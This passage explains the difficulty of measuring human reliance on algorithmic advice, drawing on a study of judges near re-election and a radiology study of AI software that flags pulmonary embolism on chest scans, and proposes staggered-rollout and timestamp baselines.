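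Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. These judges may have followed the algorithm to protect themselves, or may simply have become stricter with defendants they already considered dangerous. Comparing them with judges who faced similar elections without an algorithm would help distinguish these explanations.

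### The pulmonary embolism rollout

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses detailed records of routine work at a large US hospital system, covering 389 radiologists who read 117,063 chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Between August 2019 and July 2022, eight hospital sites introduced AI software that flags scans with a suspected clot.

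Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second.

None of these figures is a rate of reliance. If radiologists would have found a clot on 82% of the flagged scans unaided, the flags added only 2 diagnoses per 100 flagged scans. If they would have found one on 60%, the flags added 24. The overall rate of diagnosis before the rollout doesn't show how many they would have found. Radiologists then diagnosed clots on 10.1% of scans, and the AI later flagged 10.7%. Unaided agreement could have been as high as 95% if both would have picked out nearly the same scans, but the same two percentages are possible if radiologists and the AI would have picked out quite different scans.

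The share of scans with a diagnosed clot was almost unchanged after the rollout, at 10.3%. As Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out, this could mean that the AI changed few diagnoses or that it added some and removed others. Averaged over radiologists instead of scans, the rate rose from 10.5% to 12.1%. The AI may have influenced radiologists who read few scans, or different radiologists may have been reading the scans after the rollout. The records include 309 radiologists from before the AI and 187 from after it.

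The fall in rejected flags is also ambiguous. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or may have stopped checking it carefully. But a calculation casts some doubt on the idea that radiologists simply accepted more flags. Accepting another 18% of flags, which appeared on about 11% of scans, would add roughly 2 diagnoses per 100 scans. Radiologists continued to diagnose clots on 2% to 3% of unflagged scans, so the total should have risen. The monthly rate of diagnosis shows no clear rise, although it varied between 7% and 14%. The AI may therefore have begun to flag fewer scans, or scans with more obvious clots. The mix of patients also changed. Emergency departments supplied 56% of scans before the AI was introduced and 75% after.

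In records of how radiologists used the software, those who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the AI's alerts agreed with 91% of its flags, while those who did so for 8% or 45% of alerts agreed with about 81%. These records don't show how much the flags influenced them, since a radiologist who rarely looks at the AI's evidence may agree because of the flag or because the clot is plain to see.

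Later scans don't help much in checking the first diagnosis either. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan in 54% of cases. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared the clots. Fewer than 4% of patients had a second scan within that time, and doctors presumably chose them because something was still in doubt.

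### Turning the rollout into a baseline

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered rollout to estimate the AI's effects. To estimate reliance, researchers would need to run the same version of the software on the 54,150 scans from before each site's rollout. Those scans would then work like a silent period, and sites still waiting for the AI would show how agreement was changing without it.

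Suppose radiologists at the first sites would have agreed with 62% of the AI's flags on the old scans, and agreed with 70% in their first year with the AI. Suppose also that agreement with hidden flags at the waiting sites rose from 61% to 63% over the same months. Without the AI, agreement at the first sites would then have risen by the same 2 points, to 64%, so the AI would account for the other 6 points. It would have changed 6 of every 36 decisions that would otherwise have gone against it, or 17%.

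Sites that already have the AI are a poor comparison for sites that adopt it later, because radiologists at the earlier sites are still changing how they use it. If agreement rises by 12 points at a new site while still rising by 10 at an older one, subtracting the two gives an estimated effect of only 2 points. Researchers should compare new sites only with those that don't yet have the AI.

Even then, the waiting sites are smaller and may treat different patients, because the three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, all started using the AI in August and September 2019. The pandemic began a few months later and could have affected the sites differently. After July 2022 every site had the AI, so there is no unaided group for measuring its long-term influence. Radiologists who worked at sites with and without the AI could also have carried habits from one to the other.

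The software's timestamps may provide another baseline. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, and many began their report as soon as they opened it. If the hospitals kept drafts from before the alerts, these could serve as first answers that nobody had to ask for. They would cover only scans on which the radiologist had reached a view before the alert, and those are probably the easier ones.
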